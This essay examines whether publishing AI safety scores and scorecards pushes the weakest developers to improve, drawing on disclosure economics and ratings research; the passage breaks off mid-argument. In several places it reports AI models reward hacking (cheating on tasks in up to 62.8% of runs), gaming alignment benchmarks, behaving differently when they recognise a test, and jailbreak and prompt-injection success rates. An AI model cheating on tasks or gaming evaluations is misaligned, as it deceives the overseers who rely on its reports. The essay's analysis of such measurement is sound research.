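# Whether public disclosure of AI safety metrics motivates weaker developers to improve

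## What is published about AI developers' safety, and what would count as improvement

An AI safety metric is a published measure of how safe an AI system is, or of how carefully the company that built it manages risk. Research institutes, universities, testing firms and governments now publish these measures for many of the large AI developers. The publishers commonly hope that users and officials will make better choices and that developers will raise their standards. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test items), said early on that it hoped to influence developers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) states that the group wants its benchmarks to help people assess safety, to track it over time and to create incentives to improve it.

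Publishing safety metrics could raise the average score without improving the weakest developers. Suppose five developers score 40, 55, 60, 65 and 80 on some metric, an average of 60. If the top two each gain ten points after publication, the average rises to 64, but the lowest score is still 40. Evidence that safety rose on average may therefore be of little use in judging whether publication caused the lowest scorers to improve, and vice versa.

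### What is published, and for whom

Much of the published information is test results for particular models. A tester gives a model a fixed set of requests or tasks, counts how often it does something harmful, and publishes the rate. A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan opened in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) will extract help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, had the worst results.

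Benchmark builders write for several audiences. Vidgen and colleagues named three: companies that build models, companies that use someone else's model in a product, and bodies that set standards or regulate. *AILuminate* (2025), the report on the full version of the MLCommons benchmark, lists guiding the development of safety measures as its first objective, ahead of informing decisions and supporting standards and policies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives buyers more prominence and introduces an index meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

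A scorecard grades several named companies on the same list of indicators, and usually assesses the organisations as well as their models. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave letter grades to nine companies after reviewing evidence on 37 indicators, including whistleblower protections and plans for controlling very advanced systems. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a think tank, recommends changes for each company, so the intended readers include the companies as well as the press and the public. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index is more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

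Some laws and codes also require developers to report on their own safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both mandate disclosure of safety risks, but mainly for models above a threshold of training computation (10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California). A developer of smaller models can fall outside both. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the main elements of the approach that California shares with New York: public safety frameworks, model reports, reports on the risks of a company's internal use of its own models, and incident reports, with provision for redactions. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do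 if it finds them. Anyone can read the frameworks, but incident reports go first to public authorities.

### Who counts as a weaker developer

A weaker developer is one that scores low on the published safety metric, even if its models are highly capable. Capability comes from computing power, data and engineering talent. A safety score depends on whether the company used some of those resources to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to test it before release, and whether it gave someone the authority to stop a launch.

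The Gray Swan results show large differences between developers in reward hacking, the tendency of a model to cheat its way to a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, though neither company lacks money or engineers.

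But the label "weaker" fits Google as a whole only loosely. Prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker slips instructions into what the model reads, succeeded only 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even on reward hacking, Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for one Gemini 4 model and 18.6% for another released the same month. A developer is therefore weaker only on a given metric at a given date, and researchers who follow weak developers over time have to state which metric they used to pick them.

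A low grade on a scorecard can also reflect a company's failure to respond or its disagreement with the criteria. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the AI Safety Index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The article also lists Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek as not having answered the institute's survey, and all three companies that failed are among them. This is probably partly because companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys about it, and partly because the graders had less to credit without their answers. If so, a weak company could raise its grade somewhat just by replying.

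### Disclosure, practice and harm

That possibility is one example of a general problem, that "improvement" can mean several things. A company can improve its disclosure, meaning the documents, test results and survey answers it makes available. It can improve its practice, for example by running more tests or delaying a release that failed one. Its systems can also cause less harm to people. Ideally, better disclosure would lead to better practice, and better practice to less harm, but neither effect is guaranteed.

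A hypothetical developer runs a modest set of safety tests before each release and publishes nothing about them. A scorecard gives it an F for its safety framework. Over the next year, the company writes up its existing tests and posts the document on its website. Its safety practices don't change: it hires no one, adds no tests and holds back no releases. Its models also do as much harm, helping fraudsters as often as before. The company's grade still rises to a C in the next edition of the scorecard because it discloses more.

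The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Yet the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies' conduct may have improved, since a firm may do more than it writes down, but the longer documents can't show whether it did. Voluntary documents have a similar weakness. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that 498 had a model card, a short description that accompanies a model, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Much of the safety text was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or under what conditions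 its safeguards failed.

Disclosure still has value of its own, because outsiders can hardly check developers' practices without it. Some scorecards grade only disclosure, including Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A higher score on that index means that a company told the public more, which is a real improvement but does not necessarily mean its models are safer.

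Test results for models come closer to measuring harm, but they don't measure it directly. Vidgen and colleagues use a distinction from an international engineering standard, in which a hazard is a source or situation with the potential for harm, and harm is the damage or loss that people suffer as a result. A model that explains, in a laboratory test, how to make a weapon has displayed a hazard. How much harm follows depends on who uses the model and what other obstacles they face.

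The evidence is mixed on how well a test predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety performance dropped for every model tested under adversarial prompts. A developer could therefore publish a good rating for a model that becomes less safe under attack. Developers could also game a test by raising the published score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which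 makes one form of gaming harder.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what the evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the worry that models behave well only when they recognise a test. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This is a company's account of its own research, but if the findings hold more widely, a rising test score is some evidence of safer behaviour.

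### The causal question

Even if a developer's practice really has improved since a publisher graded it, it might have improved as much if the score had stayed private or if no score had existed.

These are two different comparisons. Write Y(public) for the developer's later safety if its score is public, Y(private) for its later safety if only the developer sees the score, and Y(none) for its later safety if nobody measures it. Then

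Y(public) − Y(none) = [Y(public) − Y(private)] + [Y(private) − Y(none)].

The first bracket is the effect of publicity, and the second is the effect of a developer learning its own score. If nearly all of the gain is in the second bracket, a publisher could get it by sending each developer its results privately, without embarrassing anyone.

Only one of the three values occurs for a given developer at a given time, so the other two must be estimated. A before-and-after comparison uses the developer's old score for both, which assumes that nothing else would have changed. That assumption is poor for AI developers. The five companies with fuller safety frameworks faced upcoming legal deadlines as well as a public scorecard. Training methods also improve, and a company may tighten its controls after an accident of its own or a rival's.

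### Why low scores rise by themselves

Even if none of those things happened, the lowest scorers would tend to do better next time because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a less extreme one when part of the score is chance. Chance does affect safety metrics. MLCommons warns that its results are noisy because no benchmark can cover the endless range of possible prompts, and because software grades on partly subjective criteria. A panel of experts might also have graded a little differently in another month.

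The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation between developers' scores that reflects lasting differences between them. A reliability of 1 would mean no chance at all, and a reliability of 0 would mean nothing but chance. If the average and the reliability stay the same from one round to the next, and the luck in one round has no bearing on the luck in the following one, then

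expected next score = average + reliability × (current score − average).

If the average score is 60 and the reliability is 0.7, a developer that scores 40 has an expected next score of 60 + 0.7 × (40 − 60) = 46, a gain of six points with no change in conduct. The best estimate is that 14 of the 20 points separating it from the average were a real shortfall and six were bad luck, which there is no reason to expect again. By the same formula, a developer that scores 80 is expected to fall to 74. The average stays at 60, but the weaker developers appear to catch up with the stronger ones, as an advocate of public scores would hope.

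Six points is only the expected gain. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the next score of a developer that started at 40 will typically land within about 11 points of 46, and roughly one such developer in six would reach 57 or more without having done anything. A large rise in one company's score is therefore weak evidence that it has improved. Averaging two rounds before selecting the low scorers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A developer that averaged 40 over two rounds would still have an expected next score of about 43.5.

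A comparison group deals with the problem more directly. Suppose a tester measures a large number of developers and finds that many score 40. It publishes the scores of a randomly chosen half of these and sends the other half their results privately. Bad luck is equally common in both halves, so regression to the mean raises both averages by six points. New laws and better training methods also affect both halves, adding, say, another three points. The developers with private scores then average 49 in the next round. If those with public scores average 52, a before-and-after study would attribute their whole 12-point gain to publication, when only three points were due to it.

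The comparison only works if both groups started with equally low scores. Comparing low scorers with high scorers is more misleading, because chance tends to raise the low scores and lower the high ones. In the example above, the gap between the developer at 40 and the developer at 80 shrinks from 40 points to 28 even though neither changes its conduct. The groups also need to take the same test and face the same outside pressures, and the developers whose scores are unpublished should not be reacting to publicity about their rivals' scores.

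The number of developers also matters, because luck averages out only over many of them. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, failed three, and published every grade, so there are no companies with private scores to compare them with. Scoring developers without publicly naming them is at least feasible. Vidgen and colleagues reported results for more than a dozen models when they released the trial version of the MLCommons benchmark, and anonymised all of them. They also made the testing software openly available, so a developer could find out its own score without the public learning it.

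## How publishing a score is supposed to raise quality

Economists have studied published quality scores mainly as a remedy for buyers knowing less than sellers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of that research, explains that inspection results used to go mostly to officials who could fine a business or shut it down. Governments now also post many results online and expect customers' choices to give sellers enough reason to keep quality up. Health researchers have suggested that a score might also lead to improvement because an organisation worries about its public standing or wants to do better once it sees its own results.

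Some theory implies that outside publishers are barely needed, because good sellers will reveal their own quality, which exposes the bad ones.

### Unravelling

Unravelling is the theoretical result that all but the worst sellers disclose their quality, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Grossman (1981) derived it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*.

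In a simple version, many sellers have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 per point of quality. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't tell silent sellers apart, so they pay each one based on the silent group's average quality. If every seller stays silent, that average is 50 and each seller gets $50.

A seller of quality 80 loses $30 by staying silent, so it discloses, and so does every other seller above 50. The silent group now runs from 0 to 50, and its average is 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 therefore gain by disclosing too, which cuts the average to 12.5, and the next round cuts it to 6.25. After ten rounds, only sellers with a quality below about 0.1 are still silent. If the silent group runs from 0 to t, its average is t/2 and every seller between t/2 and t gains by disclosing, so the process can't stop at any t above 0.

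Grossman reaches the same result without the rounds. He imagines a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and a seller who may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, a buyer who understands his motives will conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer will conclude that the box is empty. Even a monopolist does best by telling the whole truth, since buyers assume the worst quality consistent with his statement. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

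Sellers' quality is fixed in both models, so unravelling explains which sellers disclose but not whether they improve. It does, however, create a motive to improve. While every seller is silent, one that raises its quality from 20 to 30 still gets $50. Once all of them have disclosed, the same improvement earns it an extra $10, so it will improve if doing so costs less than $10.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI safety

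The result holds only if disclosure is cheap and buyers can verify it. Buyers must also know that the seller has information to disclose, care about that information, and treat silence as a bad sign.

If disclosing costs $10, a seller of quality t at the top of the silent group is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. The weakest sellers, those below 20, stay silent and get $10 each, so a seller that improves from 5 to 15 still gets $10. For AI developers, the direct cost of running a standard set of test questions is probably small compared with the cost of training a large model, but disclosure can carry other risks. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that publishing safety research may help adversaries defeat a company's safeguards or give competitors useful methods. These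 risks should be much lower for a bare score than for a detailed account of how a safeguard works.

Some claims about AI are easy to verify and others are hard. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim. A refusal rate on a named set of requests is closer to the diamond's weight, at least for outsiders with access to the model and the requests. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a company's safety staff can really stop a launch.

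Grossman shows that a full warranty can protect buyers when sellers can't prove quality directly. A car buyer who will be fully compensated for a breakdown doesn't need to know how good the car is, and a buyer who is offered less will infer that the car is bad. Even a monopolist with bad cars therefore offers the full warranty. But Grossman's basic model assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. The chance that an AI model contributes to a fraud also depends on who uses it, so a developer that offered a full warranty would pay for its customers' conduct.

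Buyers in Milgrom's main model can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". This seems unrealistic for AI, since a developer might run hundreds of internal tests and publish twenty. Milgrom also finds that when buyers can take in only some of the available data, the seller reports the most favourable items. Sceptical buyers can partly correct for this by assuming that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, but only if they know how many results there are.

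A developer may also have no results to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and hides bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether its silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. In the example above, suppose that half of the sellers have no test result and that buyers know this. Buyers then pay a silent seller about $41, and every seller that knows its quality is below 41 stays silent. Many aspects of AI safety have no settled test, so a buyer often can't know whether a silent developer is hiding a failure or never tested.

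How much buyers care about quality matters as much as the cost of disclosure. If buyers pay only ten cents per point and disclosure costs $5, even a seller of quality 100 gains nothing by disclosing. It would receive $10 and keep $5 after the cost of disclosure, the same $5 it would get if it and every other seller stayed silent. Even free disclosure can fail if buyers want several things and weigh them differently. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that under certain patterns of preferences a firm may choose not to reveal its quality, whether high or low. Buyers of AI models compare price, speed and capability as well as safety, so their preferences could well fit one of these patterns.

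Finally, buyers may not infer that silence means low quality. If they keep valuing silent sellers at 50, only sellers above 50 disclose, and buyers overpay for the rest, whose average quality is 25. Something like this seems to happen with open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that the model cards of 124 of the 500 most-downloaded models had no fields specifically about safety. The people who downloaded them may have assumed the models were acceptable, or may not have cared. For AI, the most doubtful conditions seem to be that buyers care about safety and that they distrust silent sellers.

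Dranove and Jin say that unravelling often fails in other markets too, and they see this as the reason for third-party disclosure. An outside body can score a seller that would rather stay hidden, but only as far as its data allow. Some hospital raters need information from the hospitals themselves, while *U.S. News & World Report* can rank colleges from public information. For AI scorecards, anyone with access to a model can test it, but graders rely largely on what a company chooses to publish or write in a survey to learn about its internal controls.

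### From a published score to better work

A published score can raise quality only if someone acts on it. Berwick, James and Coye (2003) described two pathways from measurement to improvement in US health care. People can use the data to choose among competing providers, which is the selection pathway, and providers can change how they deliver care.

The two pathways have different obstacles. People who could use quality data to choose between providers often lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to do so. Providers often lack the organisational and professional capacity to lead change, so a hospital could know that its infection rate was high and want to reduce it, but still fail. Berwick and colleagues concluded that neither pathway worked reliably at the time, and that better measurements alone would not fix this.

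Selection can also raise average quality without improving any provider. Suppose two AI developers score 40 and 80 and each has half the customers, so the average customer uses a model that scores 60. If publication moves customers until the stronger developer has 80% of them, the average customer's score rises to 72, even though neither model has changed. The customers who moved are better off, but the weaker developer improves only if it responds to losing them or to the threat of losing them. It might instead cut its prices or leave the market, and its departure would raise the average again.

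Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), treat the effect of published information as a chain of responses. Users have to build the information into their decisions, and the organisations that disclose it then have to respond to what those users do. A purchasing department does its part if it adds a minimum safety score to its standard tender form, but not if its staff read about the score in a newspaper and then buy the cheapest model. Even a minimum score in the tender form will have little effect if the developer never learns why it lost the contract, or if the contract is too small to justify the cost of improving. On this account, the number of people who have seen a scorecard is weak evidence that it works.

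In this account, the users of a score can include buyers, job applicants who turn down a badly rated developer, and officials who use scores to decide whom to investigate.

### Three channels and the evidence each would leave

*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) distinguishes three assumptions about why hospitals might improve after their results are published. The first is that patients will choose better hospitals, which will gain market share. The second is that hospitals want to protect or improve their public image. The third is that professional norms will lead a hospital to correct its shortcomings once it knows about them, even if no one else knows.

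These assumptions correspond to three channels. In the selection channel, an organisation improves because buyers leave low scorers for high scorers, or because they threaten to. In the reputation channel, it improves because it cares about its public standing, even if no buyer leaves. In the feedback channel, it improves because it learns its own score, which a private report can also supply. Berwick and colleagues' second pathway isn't a separate channel because, whatever an organisation's motive, it has to be capable of change.

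Each channel, if it were the only one at work, would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Channel | Who has to see the score | Effect of a private score | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Buyers | None | Buyers leave low scorers, or managers expect them to |
| Reputation | The public, staff, funders or peers | None | Outsiders think worse of low scorers, even if sales hold steady |
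| Feedback | Only the organisation | As large as the effect of a public score | Outsiders' opinions and choices need not change |

A study can isolate the feedback channel by comparing low scorers that received private scores with low scorers that received none. Comparing public with private scores measures only the combined effect of selection and reputation, because both require publicity. Separating the two requires evidence about buyers and public opinion. In Wisconsin, Hibbard and colleagues used insurance claims to see whether patients changed hospitals, and telephone surveys to see whether residents remembered which hospitals had done badly. They found a lasting effect on reputations but no movement of patients between hospitals.

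The selection channel may still be at work when customers don't switch, because a company that expects to lose them may improve fast enough to keep them. Researchers can ask managers what they expected at the time, though managers may prefer to say they acted out of professional pride. The channels can also affect one another. Hibbard and colleagues note that a hospital with a damaged reputation may later lose patients as doctors stop referring them, and may find it harder to recruit staff or raise money. A study lasting a few months could therefore find only an effect on reputation where a longer one would also find some selection.

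Two other complications could mislead researchers. A company that receives a private score may improve partly because it fears the next score will be public, and not because of the feedback. Regulators also read public scores, so a company that expects an investigation may improve more under a public score than under a private one, even if its sales don't change. A researcher could easily mistake this for concern about reputation.

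### The "race to the top" in AI

The claim that public grades could start a "race to the top" in AI safety relies mainly on companies' concern for their reputations. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that outsiders grade companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including how credible the framework is and how likely the company is to comply with it. They argue that many AI companies want to be seen as responsible and so might improve their frameworks after a poor grade or to be "best in class". They expect this to work better if the grades are public and people accept them as legitimate. In time, competition between companies could raise standards across the industry.

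No customer has to change suppliers for this to happen. Under the proposal, graders may also find shortcomings that a company can then fix, though a confidential report would serve that purpose just as well.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge limitations in their rubric that affect whether either channel would work. Their criteria don't specify which commitments a framework should contain, so a company with a D may not learn what to change. Many of the criteria are also hard to measure objectively, and different graders may give the same framework different grades. A company that disliked its grade could cite this to dispute the grade's legitimacy, which the effect on reputation depends on.

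The race may do little for weaker developers, because the wish to be best in class mostly motivates companies that are already near the top. Companies near the bottom would respond to the wish to avoid a poor grade. If the wish to be best is the stronger motive, the leaders will improve and raise the average while the lowest scores stay the same. The argument also applies only to companies that want to look responsible. Alaga and colleagues write that "many" do, and they say the race could happen but give no evidence that grades have had this effect.

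An earlier proposal gives buyers a larger role. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) suggests that governments measure traits such as fairness in AI systems already on the market and publish rankings. Whittlestone and Clark expect this to give buyers better information, which is a claim about selection. They also expect firms to compete for the top places, though they don't say whether the reward would be customers or prestige. They think the prospect of bad publicity and trouble with policymakers would deter companies from releasing harmful systems, which combines reputation with the threat of regulation. For environmental impact, they suggest an AI equivalent of Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products. But an efficient appliance lowers its owner's electricity bill, while a safer AI model may mostly benefit people who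 never bought it, so safety rankings could influence buyers less than the comparison implies.

Delaney and colleagues also combine channels, saying that companies with better reputations for safety will probably find it easier to attract talented staff and customers. Their evidence includes surveys in which majorities were worried about AI risks and supported work on safety. These general attitudes to AI may have little to do with whose model people buy or which company they join.

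Delaney and colleagues also describe an incentive that does not depend on published scores. Some safety research makes the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to use it, and any resulting rise in a safety score would have happened without publication.

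*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that if companies reported safety information and outside experts could check their claims, the added scrutiny would push "less cautious actors" to invest more in safety and copy other organisations' best practices. The reports would go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts, so the pressure would come from officials and peers rather than buyers. Developers would also learn from one another's tests and incidents, as well as from their own scores.

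Kolt and colleagues propose sharing other companies' safety information only with developers that contribute their own, to encourage participation and prevent free-riding. But under a voluntary scheme, a careless developer that stayed out would avoid scrutiny and miss information that might have helped it improve.

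## Why the lowest scorer may respond most, or not at all

Whether a low scorer improves depends on what a higher score would earn it and what that score would cost. In its simplest form, a developer improves if

extra sales + extra standing > cost of the improvement.

Comparing the benefit of improving with its cost requires putting a money value on standing, such as what a company saves when good engineers are easier to hire. The cost includes staff and computing power, plus any sales lost while a release waits for more tests. Publishing the score increases the benefit. Learning the score, even in private, can lower the cost a little by showing a company which faults are cheap to fix.

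### Continuous scores and letter grades

Suppose one developer scores 40 out of 100 and another scores 64, and each extra point is worth $1 million to either of them in sales and reputation. Raising a score by x points costs $(x²/20) million, so 10 points cost $5 million and 20 points cost $20 million. Each further point costs more than the last because companies make the easiest improvements first.

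If the publisher releases exact scores, both developers improve by ten points. The tenth point costs $0.95 million and earns $1 million, while the eleventh would cost $1.05 million.

Now suppose the publisher releases only letter grades. Anything below 60 is an F, and D, C, B and A follow in bands of ten points. Each step up is worth $10 million. The developer at 64 spends $1.8 million to reach 70 and earn a C. It stops there because the ten further points for a B would cost $11 million. The developer at 40 does nothing, because the 20 points it needs for a D would cost $20 million and earn it only $10 million. The average of the two rises from 52 to 55, but the lowest score stays at 40.

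With these numbers, a developer will improve enough to reach the next grade only if it is within about 14 points of it. Every developer in the D, C and B bands is that close, because those bands are ten points wide. The F band is 60 points wide, so a developer below about 46 has no reason to improve, while one at 52 would spend $3.2 million to reach 60. Letter grades can therefore work well on a developer that narrowly fails but have no effect on one far below the passing score.

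*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) reaches a similar result for pass/fail tests in a more general model. When such a test is the best design, everyone either fails or just meets the standard. The paper also notes that a rating scheme that strengthens incentives for some may weaken them for others, so a publisher who wants the largest total improvement could reasonably pick a scheme that does not motivate the weakest.

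In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI and Mistral both received an F, but xAI was much closer to a D-. The Future of Life Institute calculates the overall score by averaging six domain scores in grade points, where an A is 4.0, a D- is 0.7 and an F is 0. xAI scored 0.65, so 0.3 more points in a single domain, the difference between a D- and a D, would have raised its overall grade to a D-. Mistral scored 0.33 and would have needed about 2.2 more points, equivalent to raising one domain from an F to almost a C+. A company as close to the threshold as xAI might also cross it by luck. If Mistral rose to 0.6, it would still have an F. A careful reader could see the improvement because the institute prints the scores next to the letters, but people who read only headlines, such as eWeek's "No Major AI Lab Tops C+", would miss it.

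### Reasons for a strong response

The example assumed that both developers would find it equally hard to improve. A low scorer's first points are probably easier to earn, because it hasn't yet done things that its rivals did years ago. The institute's advice to companies fits this. It tells Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework and a whistleblower policy, which a few competent people could write in some weeks. It asks OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones. The first change requires executives to give up control, and the second requires researchers to solve open problems. Some points take even less work than writing a policy, since answering the institute's survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain.

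A low scorer can also copy other companies. Five of the nine have published safety frameworks that another could use as a template. Firms can also learn about risks from each other's releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose technologies may share the same dangers. When one firm releases its system, the other learns something about whether its own is safe, and if the dangers are identical, it learns this for certain. The drawback is that each firm may wait for the other to release first.

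If cheap first steps and copying halved the costs of the developer at 40, it would raise a continuous score by 20 points instead of ten, twice as much as the middling developer. With letter grades, a D would then cost it $10 million, exactly what the D is worth, so its costs would have to fall by more than half before it gained by improving. These lower costs are a good reason to expect laggards to respond more, although many of the cheapest steps improve a company's disclosure without changing its practices.

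Being last may also carry a stigma beyond that of a low score. Readers tend to remember the top and bottom of a list, and the institute noted in its own summary that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". Mistral could have passed DeepSeek by gaining a little over 0.14 points, and DeepSeek would then have had the same motive to pass another company. In principle, this could raise scores across the bottom of the table, one company at a time. But the process could also stop, because a company can leave last place when a rival gets worse or the publisher adds a weaker firm. The argument depends on how people read rankings, and experiments in which people learn their rank test it more directly than anything yet known about AI companies.

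### Reasons for a weak response

A low-scoring developer may gain little by improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the customer who made the image doesn't want a safer model.

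Even when safety work benefits customers, the company that paid for it may not share in the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates further down the supply chain. AI developers are mostly in the supplier's position when they sell access to other businesses.

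A low scorer's customers may be especially unlikely to reward an improvement, because those who care about safety may have already left or never bought from it. If this reduced the value of a point from $1 million to $0.2 million, the developer scoring 40 would raise a continuous score by only two points.

Some developers have to spend money before their score can rise at all. A company with no safety staff has to recruit a team before it can run a serious test, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If a team costs $6 million, the developer at 40 would spend a total of $11 million to earn $10 million from ten points, so it would not improve even under a continuous score. The developer at 64 already has a team, so it improves as before. A small company may lack the money for a team or be unable to find people willing to join. xAI could afford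 one, so its priorities are the more likely obstacle.

Testing also takes time. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each choose between releasing now and testing first, and a firm that releases first gets a larger market share. Both may release early even when they would earn more in total if both waited, and this becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows. To motivate a company to test first, a better safety score would have to be worth more than the market share the company loses by delaying.

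A company that is behind may feel this pressure more than others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who played a simplified race in which an "Unsafe" choice offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind leaned more towards "Unsafe". Being behind in the race is different from having a low safety score, but a company can be in both positions. DeepSeek got an F and had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for its index. A company in that position might take a poor safety grade only as a reminder that it is losing.

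A low-scoring developer can decide against improving because of cost alone, even if nobody there feels discouraged. The developer at 40 ignored its letter grade because the next grade was too far away to be worth the money.

### When it pays to stay worse

In all of these cases, a higher score brings the developer some benefit, though not always enough to cover the cost of improving. But *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) describes a market in which a low-quality seller would lose money by improving, even if the improvement were free.

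In their model, firms decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, then set prices. All buyers prefer higher quality, but richer buyers will pay more for it. Production costs nothing at any quality. When two firms enter, one chooses the highest quality possible and the other deliberately chooses a lower one, and both make a profit. If their products were equally good, buyers would take whichever was cheaper, and the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero.

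The table uses their formulas to show how both firms' revenue changes as the cheaper firm improves. It assumes that the richest buyer has three times the income of the poorest and that the top firm stays at quality 5. On this quality scale, 1 is as good as buying nothing and 5 is the best possible. Revenue is scaled so that the cheaper firm earns 100 at quality 2.

| Quality of the cheaper product | Cheaper firm's revenue | Top firm's revenue |
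|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 44 | 667 |
| 4 | 17 | 333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The cheaper firm serves the same sixth of buyers at quality levels 2, 3 and 4, so its losses there come entirely from lower prices. The top firm loses too, so a leading AI developer in such a market would have a commercial reason not to help a weaker one copy its safety methods.

A public score could reinforce this separation by making the difference in quality easier to see. *Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014) found that after American nursing homes began receiving ratings of one to five stars, prices rose 3.0 to 7.2 percent more at top-ranked homes than at bottom-ranked ones. We would expect this if ratings help good and bad sellers settle into different parts of a market, but also if families merely became willing to pay more for five stars. The price difference also doesn't show whether the worst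 homes improved.

It is doubtful how far this economic model applies to AI. With three or more firms in the market, its result reverses, and they all choose the top quality and make no profit. If entering costs anything, only two firms enter, whereas the institute graded nine AI developers. Shaked and Sutton say that more products can survive when incomes vary more widely, but they could not extend their result on differentiation beyond two firms. All buyers in their model also want higher quality, but some buyers of AI models don't care about safety and others prefer a model that refuses less. That last group strengthens the case for staying different, because a developer known for a cheap, permissive model might lose its most loyal customers by raising its safety score.

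### Effort moves towards what is measured

A metric covers only some of a developer's safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only a few. Its leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

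The model sides with the opponents when two kinds of work compete for the same time. A worker moves effort between tasks until the last hour brings the same return in each, so a reward for one task draws hours away from the others. If one task can be measured exactly and another not at all, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces.

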